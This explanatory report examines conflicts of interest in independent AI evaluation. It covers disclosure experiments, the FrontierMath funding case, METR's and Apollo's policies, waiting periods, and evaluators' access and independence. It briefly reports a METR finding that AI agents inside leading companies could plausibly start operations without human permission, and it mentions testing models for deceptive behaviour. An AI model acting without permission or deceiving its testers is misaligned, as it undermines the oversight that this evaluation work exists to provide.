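Advisers in the coin and house experiments could not refuse their conflict of interest. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested what happens when advisers can. Advisers knew how many dots in a grid of 900 were filled in, while listeners saw only nine of the dots. Listeners earned $5 if they guessed the total to within ten, but advisers earned the most, $10, if the listener guessed at least 100 too high.

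When advisers could not avoid a conflict of interest, disclosure again made their advice more biased. Those who had to disclose the conflict overstated the number of dots by 92 on average, compared with 29 for those who did not. Sah and Loewenstein then let new advisers choose between the conflicted payment and one that rewarded accurate guesses. Without disclosure, 63% took the conflicted payment, but only 33% did when they had to disclose it. With disclosure, the share of listeners who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%.

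A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, gave a similar result. Mandatory disclosure cut the share of advisers who accepted the conflict of interest from 39% to 16%. Voluntary disclosure cut it to 24%, but the experimenters told listeners whenever an adviser had chosen not to disclose. Outside the laboratory, people can more easily overlook a failure to disclose. Sah and Loewenstein mention research showing that films studios release without showing them to critics earn more than films with bad reviews, because some people don't guess why there are no reviews.

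In the third experiment, advisers who kept the conflict overstated the number of dots by about 145 whether or not they had to disclose it, so the benefit of disclosure came from advisers who turned the conflict down. This is a good argument for making AI researchers disclose shares, which they can sell or refuse, but a weaker one for disclosing past jobs and friendships, which they can't easily change. Turning down a chance of $10 is also much easier than giving up $10 million in equity, so a researcher with that much may decide to disclose it and keep it.

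### Why listeners struggle to correct

Suppose a listener hears Ruth say "two years", learns about her shares and settles on four. If Ruth had said "ten years", the same listener might have settled on twelve. Psychologists use the term anchoring for the way people start from a number they have heard and adjust it too little.

Cain's dissertation describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States, then about 281 million. Some first saw a suggestion of 422 million and others 141 million. Higher suggestions led to higher answers. Warning students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low, made no significant difference.

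Disclosure can also pressure listeners to follow advice. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which listeners chose between two dice with different prizes. Some advisers would win something only if the listener picked the worse die. When these advisers told listeners to pick it, 52% complied if they did not know about the conflict of interest, and 81% complied if the adviser disclosed it. The listeners who knew trusted the advice less but felt uncomfortable rejecting it, partly because this would suggest they thought the adviser was corrupt.

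The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else, when listeners had time to think, and when they chose in private. An official who consults Ruth could therefore get a list of her ties from a colleague before the meeting and decide after she has left. Newspaper readers face less of this pressure because they never have to disagree with her in person.

Some listeners trust an adviser more after a disclosure. Loewenstein and colleagues note that listeners may take the disclosure as a sign of honesty, or take payments from a company as a sign of professional standing. This confusion is especially easy in AI, because "formerly at OpenAI" is both a credential and a tie. The inference is partly reasonable in Ruth's case, since three companies thought she was worth hiring, but her shares are not evidence of her skill.

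In another experiment in the review, people gave conflicted advice less weight when they also heard from an adviser without a conflict. This seemed to work only if they received both opinions at once, knew which adviser had the conflict and could see that the conflicted advice was clearly biased. People can rarely see such bias in a forecast about AI.

### When listeners discount good work

Listeners can also correct too much. In 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published an experiment in which doctors read summaries of invented drug trials that varied in rigour and in who had paid for them. The doctors gave industry-funded trials less credence, whether or not the trials were rigorous. Some suspicion of company trials is reasonable, because companies may not publish the ones that go badly. But a doctor who discounts a rigorous trial too heavily may fail to prescribe a drug that works.

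Readers can easily make both mistakes with AI companies' claims. OpenAI's staff had an obvious interest in arguing that the ARC-AGI-3 harness was holding their model back, but ARC Prize's own tests later suggested that the technical problem was real. Readers who dismissed the argument because of that interest would have missed the problem. Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in merged code, and it would have been too trusting to read this as an eightfold increase in productivity, as Anthropic itself warned.

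A reader can easily make both mistakes about Ruth, rejecting her measurement of C's model because of her shares, even though she has published everything needed to repeat it, and then accepting her forecast because she was so open about them. He would do better to ask which parts of her work the shares could have influenced. They could have influenced almost every step of the forecast, but in the measurement they could mainly have affected her choice of papers and settings, which he can check.

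### The FrontierMath case

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems that it kept unpublished so that AI companies could not train models on them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it solved 25.2% of the problems. The previous best score was 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

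That day Epoch AI also updated its paper on the benchmark to thank OpenAI for "their support in creating the benchmark". Readers could not tell from this that OpenAI had paid for the problems, owned them and could see most of the solutions.

The rest came out in January 2025, after one of Epoch AI's contractors complained on LessWrong, an online forum. According to the post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed confidentiality agreements and been told not even to email about their work. Most believed that only Epoch AI would use the problems. The Decoder reported that there were more than 60 mathematicians and repeated the post's claim that nobody had told them about OpenAI's involvement, even after the o3 announcement.

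Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post. He said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. Some of the mathematicians had heard that an AI company was paying, but not which one.

Epoch AI then published a fuller account. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50, still being completed, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI also acknowledged that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that the sponsor was an AI company. If it had told all of them at least that much, some might have declined to take part.

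Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. Several people who replied to him thought this missed the main risk. OpenAI's researchers could keep the promise and still use the problems to improve their models, by testing many experimental models on them and choosing which to develop further. Epoch AI's lead mathematician wrote that he believed o3's score was legitimate, but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI had not seen.

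A reader who knew only that OpenAI had funded the benchmark might have worried that Epoch AI would be lenient. OpenAI's access to the solutions was a more direct reason for caution about the score, and it gave OpenAI an advantage over competitors without that access. Fortune (2025) quoted the AI critic Gary Marcus, who called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" from a scientific perspective.

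Epoch AI promised to publish information about industry funding and access to the data, and to tell future contributors about both before they start work. The benchmark has since become much less useful for comparing the best models. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the hardest tier and that Epoch AI considered the tier saturated, meaning the best models now solve nearly all of it.

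### What readers can do with METR's disclosures

METR discloses more about its ties than many organisations do. Besides the shared research centre, Constellation, and the close personal relationships that NPR reported, METR acknowledges using "significant free tokens" from AI companies. It can't take donations from the leading companies' employees.

Readers can tell from these disclosures which way METR's interests pull, but not how strongly. "Significant" could mean a small part of METR's costs or a sum it could never replace. The statement about relationships leaves out which companies the friends or partners work for and what part the METR staff played in the evaluation. METR has good reason not to publish details of its employees' private lives, but it could say whether anyone with a close friend or partner at the assessed company had approved the conclusions. Readers could then better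 judge whether a friendship might have affected the result.

Readers can also check whether a company was involved in each METR evaluation. In its list of research, METR labels its work on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 "Partnership" and its 2025 work on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen "No company involvement". It would be a warning sign if METR were consistently gentler in its partnerships, though a fair comparison would be difficult because the models also differ.

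Readers can't assume they know all of METR's ties, because some may remain private. METR's confidentiality policy covers funding, relationships with AI companies and unreleased models, and sorts this information into six levels, from public to restricted to a few people.

METR's most useful disclosure is a note to its Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, because it describes how the ties affected the work. METR stood by its conclusions but wrote that its need for good relations with companies had affected the project's design and some smaller decisions. It let companies withdraw without anyone finding out, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

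Readers can use the note to interpret what the report leaves out. If the report doesn't say that one company is more careful than another, this is hardly evidence that they are equally careful. Likewise, a lack of minor criticisms is little evidence that the companies had no minor faults. But the note gives no particular reason to doubt the report's main finding, that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small operations without human permission. METR published that finding even though it was unwelcome to all four companies.

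SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that it had narrowed its assessment of Astra and been given only four business days for testing. OpenAI had agreed to five, and according to AEF-1, 20 are often needed. If SecureBio had found no dangerous ability in that time, readers would have known that the result was only weak evidence that Astra was safe.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer so that readers can judge whether a result needs further independent testing. Most readers can more realistically ask for another test than work out how much a friendship at Constellation might have changed a conclusion.

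Comparing METR with evaluators that disclose less can also mislead readers. NPR found that when the consulting firm Accenture agreed to evaluate Anthropic from the inside, neither company's press release acknowledged the potential conflict of interest from their other business together. Someone who reads only what each evaluator publishes about itself could easily conclude that METR has more conflicts than Accenture. If readers penalise evaluators for disclosing ties without considering what others leave out, evaluators will have good reason to disclose less.

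## Rules for people: exclusion, recusal, shares and waiting periods

Disclosure leaves readers to work out how much a tie matters. An organisation that assesses AI companies can do some of that work for them by deciding who may take part. It can turn away everyone who has worked for an AI company (exclusion), require people to sell their shares (divestment) or keep someone off a particular assessment (recusal). It can also make people wait between working for a company and assessing it, whichever comes first (a cooling-off period), or regularly change who assesses each company (rotation).

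Research institutions rarely begin by excluding people with conflicts of interest. Under MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy*, a researcher with a conflict may sometimes keep the financial interest and still do the research. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, asks grant assessors to disclose an interest and then eliminate or manage it. UKRI's *Declaration of interests guidance for assessors reviewers and panellists* adds that assessors must be seen to be impartial.

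### Selling shares and stepping aside

If Ruth sells her $400,000 of shares in each of A and B, she no longer gains when investors believe her forecast. But she pays tax on any profit and misses any later rise in the price. US tax law lets federal officials postpone the tax when their jobs require them to sell, but it doesn't let an evaluator's staff do the same.

A recruit who holds shares in AI companies may be unable to sell them. Shares in a private company often have no open market, and even when Anthropic went public, most employees could sell only a tenth of theirs on the first day. An evaluator that insists on an immediate sale could therefore lose a recruit who is willing to sell. It could instead hire her and keep her off work involving those companies until she has sold her shares.

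The evaluator also has to decide which shares matter. If it is assessing C and asks only about shares in C, it will find no conflict for Ruth, although a bad result for C might raise the value of her shares in A and B. A rule that covers shares in every leading AI company would identify this conflict. But the rule can't sensibly cover every investment, since almost anyone with a pension fund owns a little of Microsoft and of Google's parent company. US government ethics rules exempt holdings through diversified funds, where one company's performance has little effect on the fund's value.

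Recusal is less drastic than exclusion, because Ruth can keep both her shares and her job. Under UKRI's *Conflicts of interest*, reviewers should not assess an application where they may have a conflict. This works well for a grant committee with 50 applications, which can do without one member for two of them. An AI evaluator may have only five or six companies to assess, so if it recuses Ruth from three, it loses about half of the work she could do, along with her most useful knowledge. For a forecast about the whole field, recusal amounts to exclusion, because every company has a stake in the answer.

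Recusal also works only if it is complete. Ruth could step aside from an assessment of A and still influence it by commenting on drafts or talking to the team over lunch. Anthropic and METR announced a stricter separation in October 2026. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. The barrier is presumably meant to protect Anthropic's secrets, but an evaluator could use the same kind to keep out a recused colleague.

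### Waiting periods and rotation

A waiting period between leaving a company and assessing it gives loyalty time to fade and makes people less likely to judge their own work. Ruth left C in March 2026. If she assessed C that November, she might be testing safeguards she had helped to build.

If she had to wait a year, she could start in March 2027. Meanwhile, she could keep up her general skills by testing other companies' models, so a wait that applies only to C does far less harm than one that applies to all AI companies. But a year is long enough for much of her knowledge of C to go out of date, and probably not long enough for her friendships there to fade.

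A waiting period between assessing a company and joining it reduces the bias that comes from hoping for a job there. Credit-rating analysts inflated the ratings of companies they were about to join, and they would have had less reason to do so if they had had to wait a year. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the wait could also cover competitors of the company assessed. This would remove the temptation for an evaluator to be hard on company A because she hopes to work at company B. But it would also close most of the industry to her for a year, perhaps without pay. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that such waits could make evaluators harder to recruit. The candidates put off might be among the best, since Kempf found that the analysts who later moved to investment banks had been more accurate than their colleagues.

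Charnock and colleagues cite US laws on auditors and bank examiners as precedents, though both are narrower than the waits they suggest for AI. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an accounting firm may not audit a company if one of the company's top executives or finance officers worked for the firm on the company's audit within the previous year. If someone moves too soon, the firm loses a client and the company has to find a new auditor, so both have a reason to respect the wait.

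The law on bank examiners covers only senior examiners with broad, continuing responsibility for a particular bank. Those who had that responsibility for at least two of their last twelve months in the job may not take paid work from that bank for a year after leaving, but they may join a different bank immediately.

Both laws deal with people who leave the overseer for the company it oversees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how outside auditors could check leading AI companies' safety and security claims, proposes waiting periods in both directions. A waiting period for people moving from a company to its overseer matters more in AI than it would in banking, because so many AI evaluators learned their skills at the companies, while banking regulators train many of their own examiners.

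Rotation is meant to stop evaluators from getting too comfortable with the people they assess. US law requires the lead partner on a company's audit to hand over after five years, and inspectors at American nuclear plants may stay at one site for up to seven. Five years would be a very long time at an AI company, but frequent rotation wastes effort because each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems. If that takes three weeks, it uses up a quarter of a 12-week stay but only about 6% of a year.

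An evaluator with six people inside a company, as METR has at Anthropic, could replace two at a time so that four always know the systems. If it has no replacements to send, its staff outside the company could regularly review the findings, as Charnock and colleagues suggest. These reviewers would be less attached to the company's staff, but would find it harder to notice what the embedded team had missed.

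### Whether to exclude everyone with past ties

Excluding people with ties to AI companies is the simplest rule to enforce, because it requires only checking their CVs. But it would remove many of the people who can do the work. Robin Bloomfield told NPR that such people will probably have had some contact with the companies. For the same reason, Charnock and colleagues think a blanket ban on people with prior connections would probably be "both impractical and undesirable".

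METR would look very different under such a ban. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reports that its founder, Beth Barnes, spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI. She had also worked at Google's DeepMind, and METR's staff include former employees of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, as El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* reports. Barnes told TIME that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and left in 2022 partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop AI safety tests. A rule based on work history would have treated her the same as someone who left OpenAI on good terms and hoped to return.

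A ban on evaluators who have worked for an AI company could leave too few qualified people. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people are qualified to work inside AI companies as evaluators, and 70 of them have worked for one. The ban would leave 30, just enough for teams of six at five companies, with nobody to rotate in, check the teams' findings or replace someone who falls ill.

A ban on past ties would also miss people who hope for their first job at an AI company. A 25-year-old evaluator hoping for one may want C's approval more than Ruth does.

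The opposing argument is that if a field can't find enough assessors without ties to AI companies, it should train some. The pool is small partly because nobody has made it larger, and evaluators have little reason to do so if they can always use the shortage as an excuse. Universities already teach most of the necessary skills, and METR's three-week pilot at Anthropic suggests that people may be able to learn the rest with access to a company but no job there. Money may not be the main obstacle, at least for METR, which said in August that it had raised $71 million in six months, according to El Destape.

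This is a good argument for training, but a weaker one for a ban now. Trainees would still need the companies' permission to work with their internal systems. Once they were trained, companies that can pay far more than a nonprofit would want to hire them. A waiting period after assessments would slow these departures, but it would also make training less appealing to people who want to keep their options open.

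Whether to ban people with ties depends partly on when the assessment takes place. A ban would weaken a team that has to start next month, but there is time to train people without ties for an assessment in 2030. If an evaluator says in 2030 that it could find nobody without ties, a reader could fairly ask how many people it had tried to train.

Li estimates that banning grant reviewers with ties to applicants would lower the quality of funded research by 2 to 3%, which gives some idea of how much a ban could hurt evaluation. Some people would accept a loss of that size in return for greater public trust. But the committees she studied had other experts to rely on, so the loss could easily be larger for an AI evaluator that has only one person who understands a company's training system.

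### Weighing the need for an expert

US law lets officials weigh an expert's conflict of interest against the need for her services. Outside experts on government advisory committees may not normally take part in a matter that affects their own finances or those of a spouse, a child under 18, or any organisation with which they are negotiating about a job. But the official who appoints an expert can grant a waiver by certifying in writing that "the need for the individual's services outweighs the potential for a conflict of interest". The FDA uses this test for its drug committees and publishes the waivers.

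To apply the test well, an official has to compare Ruth with the next best person. Suppose an agency wants to know whether C's tests brought out the best its model could do, and Ruth would spot 90% of serious mistakes. If someone without shares in any AI company would spot 85%, the agency hardly needs Ruth. If the best alternative would spot 40%, the case for a waiver is much stronger. Nobody has such exact figures, but the official can at least record whom the agency approached and why each person was unsuitable.

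The size of the conflict depends on the question as well as the amount of money. Ruth's $800,000 in shares matters little if she is only judging whether C's testers used the right settings, because colleagues can rerun the test. It matters more if she is estimating how soon AI will automate research.

One weakness of the test is that an official who needs to fill a committee can easily persuade himself that the expert is indispensable. In the study of the FDA's committee on gastrointestinal drugs, every adviser with a conflict had a waiver. This doesn't prove that the FDA granted waivers too freely, since any experts it refused would not have voted. But an AI evaluator that adopted the test should probably give the decision to someone who isn't responsible for finishing the assessment on time.

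The National Academies committee recommended a stricter approach for panels that write medical guidelines, which should generally exclude people with conflicts. If a panel can't do without them, it should publicly document that it tried to find people without conflicts, choose a chair without a conflict and keep conflicted members to a distinct minority. These members should not deliberate on, draft or vote on recommendations that their conflicts affect.

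An AI evaluator could use Ruth in much the same way. She could tell the team which settings to try on C's model, or which internal records to ask for, and leave before the team discusses the results. The team would keep most of the benefit of her experience, because others can check whether her suggestions work. It would lose her help in interpreting ambiguous evidence, where her experience is also useful but bias is hardest to detect.

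### What AI evaluators require of their staff

METR's public statement of its policy covers every kind of conflict but doesn't automatically exclude anyone. METR commits to "mitigating conflicts of interest where possible, and disclosing any unmitigated conflicts" in its reports on companies, so how strict the policy is depends on what METR considers possible.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has a firmer but narrower rule. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) commits the organisation to recusing anyone "considered to have a financial interest in an organization we are evaluating" from that evaluation. The rule makes no exception for people who are hard to replace. But it doesn't cover friendship, and somebody still has to decide what counts as a financial interest.

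These rules lead to different results for the METR evaluator who was reportedly discussing a job with Anthropic. METR disclosed the situation, as its policy requires when it doesn't remove a conflict. Apollo would have had to decide whether a possible future salary is a financial interest. Under the rules for American officials, Anthropic's financial interests would have counted as the evaluator's own as soon as negotiations began, and the evaluator would have needed either recusal or a waiver.

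According to Clubic, Anthropic also requires that the evaluators it works with hold no Anthropic shares and not depend on the company financially or operationally. Operational independence could be hard to achieve, since evaluators can't test unreleased models unless companies let them.

Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial relationships as well as waiting periods. Staff of METR and Apollo Research contributed to the paper, and its lead author, Miles Brundage, worked at OpenAI until 2024. Several contributors were therefore recommending rules that could restrict their own or their colleagues' careers, which makes it less likely that they wrote the rules to suit themselves.

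The table applies some of these rules to Ruth in November 2026. The one-year wait is an example, and is as long as the waits in the US laws on auditors and bank examiners.

| Rule | Could she assess A? | Could she assess C? | Could she help forecast the whole field? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion for any past job at an AI company | No | No | No |
| No shares in any leading AI company | After selling A and B | After selling A and B | After selling A and B |
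| Apollo's recusal rule | After selling A | Yes | Unclear, as the rule concerns evaluations of particular organisations |
| One-year wait after leaving the company assessed | Yes | From March 2027 | Unclear, as C is only part of the field |
| METR's policy | Possibly, with disclosure | Possibly, with disclosure | Possibly, with disclosure |

Apollo's rule alone would let her assess C, where she has close friends and may want another job. The waiting period would prevent that, but it would let her assess A, in which she holds $400,000 of shares, and which Apollo's rule would stop her from assessing. If the evaluator used both rules, she could assess all three companies from March 2027, provided she had sold her shares. She would still have friends at C, and because she may want a job there, she would also need to wait after the assessment before taking one.

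These rules work least well for the forecast, even though that is where her shares are most likely to bias her. Recusal and waiting periods are mostly designed for assessments of one company, so an evaluator that publishes forecasts needs a rule about holdings in the whole industry, such as the one in the second row.

### Public panels

Governments face the same choices when they appoint experts to advise on AI in general. The EU's AI Act creates a scientific panel that advises the European Commission's AI Office and can alert it to risks from the most capable models. The Act requires panel members to show "independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models". The members' declarations of interests are public.

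"Any provider" covers far more than the leading AI companies. A professor who advises a small firm that sells AI software to hospitals could have the same difficulty as one who advises OpenAI. But the Act sets no waiting period after a tie ends. Ruth would almost certainly have to sell her shares to join the panel, and the Commission would then have to decide whether someone who left C eight months ago is independent of it.

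The United Nations chose a looser rule for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation.

The limit on shared affiliations prevents one company from dominating the panel, which gives some protection against company-specific bias. It does little about industry-wide bias, because ten companies could fill half the seats with two members each and still meet the limit. Ruth could keep her shares and join the panel, as long as she disclosed them.

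The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, relies more on who controls the text. Governments nominate an advisory panel, but the independent experts who write the report have full discretion over its content. This makes it harder for a government or company to remove an unwelcome finding. That discretion doesn't address a writer's own shares or friendships, which need rules for individuals.

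The differences partly reflect what the panels do. The EU's panel can trigger action against a particular company, so a member's tie to that company or its rivals could do direct harm. The UN panel summarises evidence for 193 countries, and if it excluded everyone from industry, it would lose people who know what the companies are building. But a summary of how fast AI is advancing can affect every company at once, so the UN has reason to consider members' shares as well as their affiliations.

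### Friendship and shared outlook

No practical rule removes all conflicts that come from friendship. UKRI's definition of a conflict includes relationships, and an evaluator can easily recuse somebody married to an executive of the company it is assessing. It is harder to decide when to recuse former teammates, housemates and people who meet at the same parties. If METR recused everyone with a friend at Anthropic, it might lose nearly as many people as it would under a ban on past employees. It could more easily keep those with the closest relationships from having the final say on its conclusions.

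Shared beliefs are even harder to regulate. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have faced attacks for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Many people in the movement worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. According to El Destape, David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic.

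The two criticisms suggest biases that could run in opposite directions. An evaluator who shares the movement's fears might be too quick to see danger in a model, but if she also shares friends and funders with Anthropic, she might believe that company's assurances too easily. Selling shares would change neither tendency, and waiting a year probably wouldn't either.

A rule excluding people for their beliefs about AI would do more harm than good. People who have studied AI for years nearly always have a view on how dangerous it is and how fast it is advancing, and those who dismiss the risk can be as committed to their view as those who fear it. A government that excluded either group would decide part of the answer before the assessment began.

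A company that chooses its own evaluators could still pick the one whose views it likes best, even if all the candidates own no shares, have completed every waiting period and have no friends on its staff. Experts told Reuters they were concerned about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out the reviews.

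## Rules for evaluating organisations: money, access and control of the report

A company can influence an outside assessment by choosing the evaluator, paying for the work, granting access to its models and controlling what the evaluator publishes. Rules for individual staff don't remove any of these influences. Ruth could sell her shares and stay away from C for a year, but the evaluator she advises would still need C's permission to test C's next model.

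### Four levers

| Lever | How a company could misuse it | What could limit the misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Hire someone else after a harsh report | Donations, or a shared fund that pays evaluators |
| Access | Allow too little time, or withhold important models and records | Agreed minimum terms, or a legal right to access |
| Choice of evaluator | Pick the one most likely to approve | A public body that picks or licenses evaluators |
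| Publication | Cut evidence, or refuse to approve the report | Final say for the evaluator, and a public note of any cuts |

The leading AI companies currently hold most of these means of influence, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Removing one leaves the others in place. For example, an evaluator that accepts no money can still run out of time, and having the final say over its report doesn't let an evaluator cover records it hasn't seen.

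METR and Redwood researchers first planned to spend two days at OpenAI for their investigation in the summer of 2026, Reuters reported. They ended up spending six days there over three visits, and received the fuller records they had asked for only on the last visit. If OpenAI had held them to two days, their report could have been much weaker even without censorship.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the power to design an evaluation from control of the resources it needs, such as models, computing power and funding. In the twelve African AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 that it examined, evaluators who designed the work but did not control these resources never achieved more than partial independence. This is partly true by definition, since the paper counts secure access to resources as part of independence. But the distinction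 fits METR well, because METR designs its own tests while the companies supply the unreleased models.

Working for several companies reduces this dependence less than one might expect. Suppose five companies each supply a fifth of an evaluator's access. If a harsh report offends only the company it covers, the evaluator loses 20% of its access. But managers at the other four can read the report too, and if they all decide not to invite the evaluator, it loses all its access. Rumman Chowdhury, a co-author of Kalkar's paper who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, "explicitly or implicitly", that their privileged access comes at a cost.

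### Donations or fees

METR and Apollo Research have opposite policies on payment. METR accepts free tokens but takes no money from AI companies or from employees of the leading ones. Its funding comes from other donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. Apollo Research generally charges the organisations it works for a fair market price. It refuses payments that depend on the outcome, as well as grants or investments from those organisations outside its contracts.

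The argument for METR's policy is that a company can't threaten to stop paying an evaluator it doesn't pay. METR also says independent funding lets it pursue the research it considers most promising, which may not be the research a company would pay for.

The free tokens weaken this argument somewhat. A single run of GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games cost between $26,000 and $50,000 in the examples above, so ten runs could cost half a million dollars. Adan and colleagues treat philanthropic grants as under an evaluator's control for the period they cover, but credits from a provider as only partly under its control, because the provider can withdraw them. METR raised $71 million in six months and could probably pay for many of its tokens without free credits, but a smaller evaluator might have to stop testing. Even METR can't buy access to an unreleased model that a company doesn't want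 it to see.

Apollo argues that evaluation should become a functioning industry like larger, established ones, which requires evaluators to earn enough to do the work. Fees also make the companies that create the risk pay for evaluation, instead of charities. A contract may give an evaluator more security than free access does, since a company can cut off free tokens more easily than it can end four months of work it has agreed to pay for.

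Fees give evaluators an incentive to please companies that might hire them again. Suppose an evaluator charges $1 million for an assessment and hopes to sell the same company four more. Its fee for the current assessment doesn't depend on the result, but a harsh report might cost it $4 million in future work. Apollo's ban on outcome-based pay doesn't remove this incentive. Apollo presents market fees as the right arrangement until the field is mature enough for other mechanisms to work.

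Donors can have interests too. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many evaluators belong to one network, funded largely by effective altruism money, and that the same people keep appearing on their boards. For example, a METR board member was previously a founding adviser at Transluce. If the same few donors support most evaluators and share a view about the dangers of AI, agreement among those evaluators is weaker evidence than it looks. METR at least names many of its donors, so readers can look up those donors' investments.

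Kalkar and colleagues consider a third option, a fund that companies could pay into while someone else chose and paid the evaluators. This would weaken companies' control over both the choice of evaluators and their pay, though whoever ran the fund would then have considerable power over evaluators.

The access and publication terms probably matter more for judging a particular report than the difference between METR's policy and Apollo's does. Nobody appears to have compared the findings of paid and unpaid AI evaluators, and both need the companies' permission to see unreleased models.

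### What AEF-1 asks for

AEF-1, which appeared in December 2025, is the evaluators' own attempt to set minimum terms. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Evaluators who adopt it answer its checklist about each evaluation. Its conditions fall roughly under three headings:

- **Independence.** The company under assessment must not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The evaluator has to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including equity that a competitor holds in it, and whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.
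- **Access.** Evaluators need, at minimum, to be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally to examine its internals. They also need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time.
- **Autonomy and transparency.** Evaluators decide the scope, the methods and how to present the results, and explain their methods. They also publish a policy on how they report vulnerabilities they discover.

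Bak-Coleman thinks the independence rules have many loopholes. The employment question covers only current employment, so an evaluator who left the company last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. By contrast, the journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. In its study of Anthropic, METR answered no even though one evaluator had job talks with the company, but it disclosed those talks separately.

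He also points out that the ban on control covers only the company under assessment, so Anthropic could control an evaluator that assesses OpenAI, although the evaluator would have to disclose any equity Anthropic held. American cardiology guidelines are stricter. They count a panel member's tie to a maker of a competing product as relevant, and a member with such a tie may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

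The Forum could easily close both gaps by extending the employment question to recent jobs, consulting and current negotiations, and the control rule to competitors. It is harder to see how any wording could address an evaluator's hope of being invited back, another weakness on Bak-Coleman's list.

### Four days to test Astra

SecureBio had four business days to test GPT-6 Astra, although AEF-1 describes 20 as often necessary. A voluntary standard can specify how much time testing often needs, but it can't ensure that evaluators get it.

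AEF-1 didn't ensure that SecureBio got even the fifth day that OpenAI had agreed to. But SecureBio could report the shortfall in the AEF-1 checklist, which also gave readers a figure to compare it with. Without these, someone reading a short summary in OpenAI's documents might have assumed that SecureBio had as long as it needed.

Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Even 14 days include only ten working days, half of what AEF-1 suggests. Evaluators have an interest in asking for more time, but SecureBio narrowed its assessment, which is evidence that the deadline affected the work.

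SecureBio could have refused to do the test on those terms. OpenAI might then have released Astra with no outside biology test, or found a less careful tester. Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power", and that what evaluators accept depends on their dignity. Refusals would put more pressure on companies if most qualified evaluators agreed to refuse together, or if a company could not release a model without a test.

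### The pledges of September and the choice of Accenture

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Altman also promised "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

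Anthropic soon named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture also works with Anthropic to encourage businesses to adopt Anthropic's tools, and it could find it harder to persuade clients to use Claude if Faculty found that Claude was unsafe. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical because evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports.

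On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out terms that more than 200 people eventually signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Under these terms, evaluators should have full editorial control and should not be owned or governed by leading AI companies. They should accept no reward that depends on their findings and have no "other significant commercial business" with the companies.

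METR's and Apollo's policies on payment both fit these terms. Whether Accenture fits them depends on how much other business it does with Anthropic, and on whether a reader judges that business by its share of Accenture's total revenue or by how much it matters to the people running the evaluation. Anthropic's rule against financial dependence is looser, since a large consultancy could do a lot of business with Anthropic without depending on it.

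The Forum's members also gain from a rule that excludes big consultancies, because it leaves more work for specialists like them. That is a reason to examine the rule, but the case for it is still fairly strong, because Accenture would have a commercial reason to want Claude to look safe regardless of who pointed this out.

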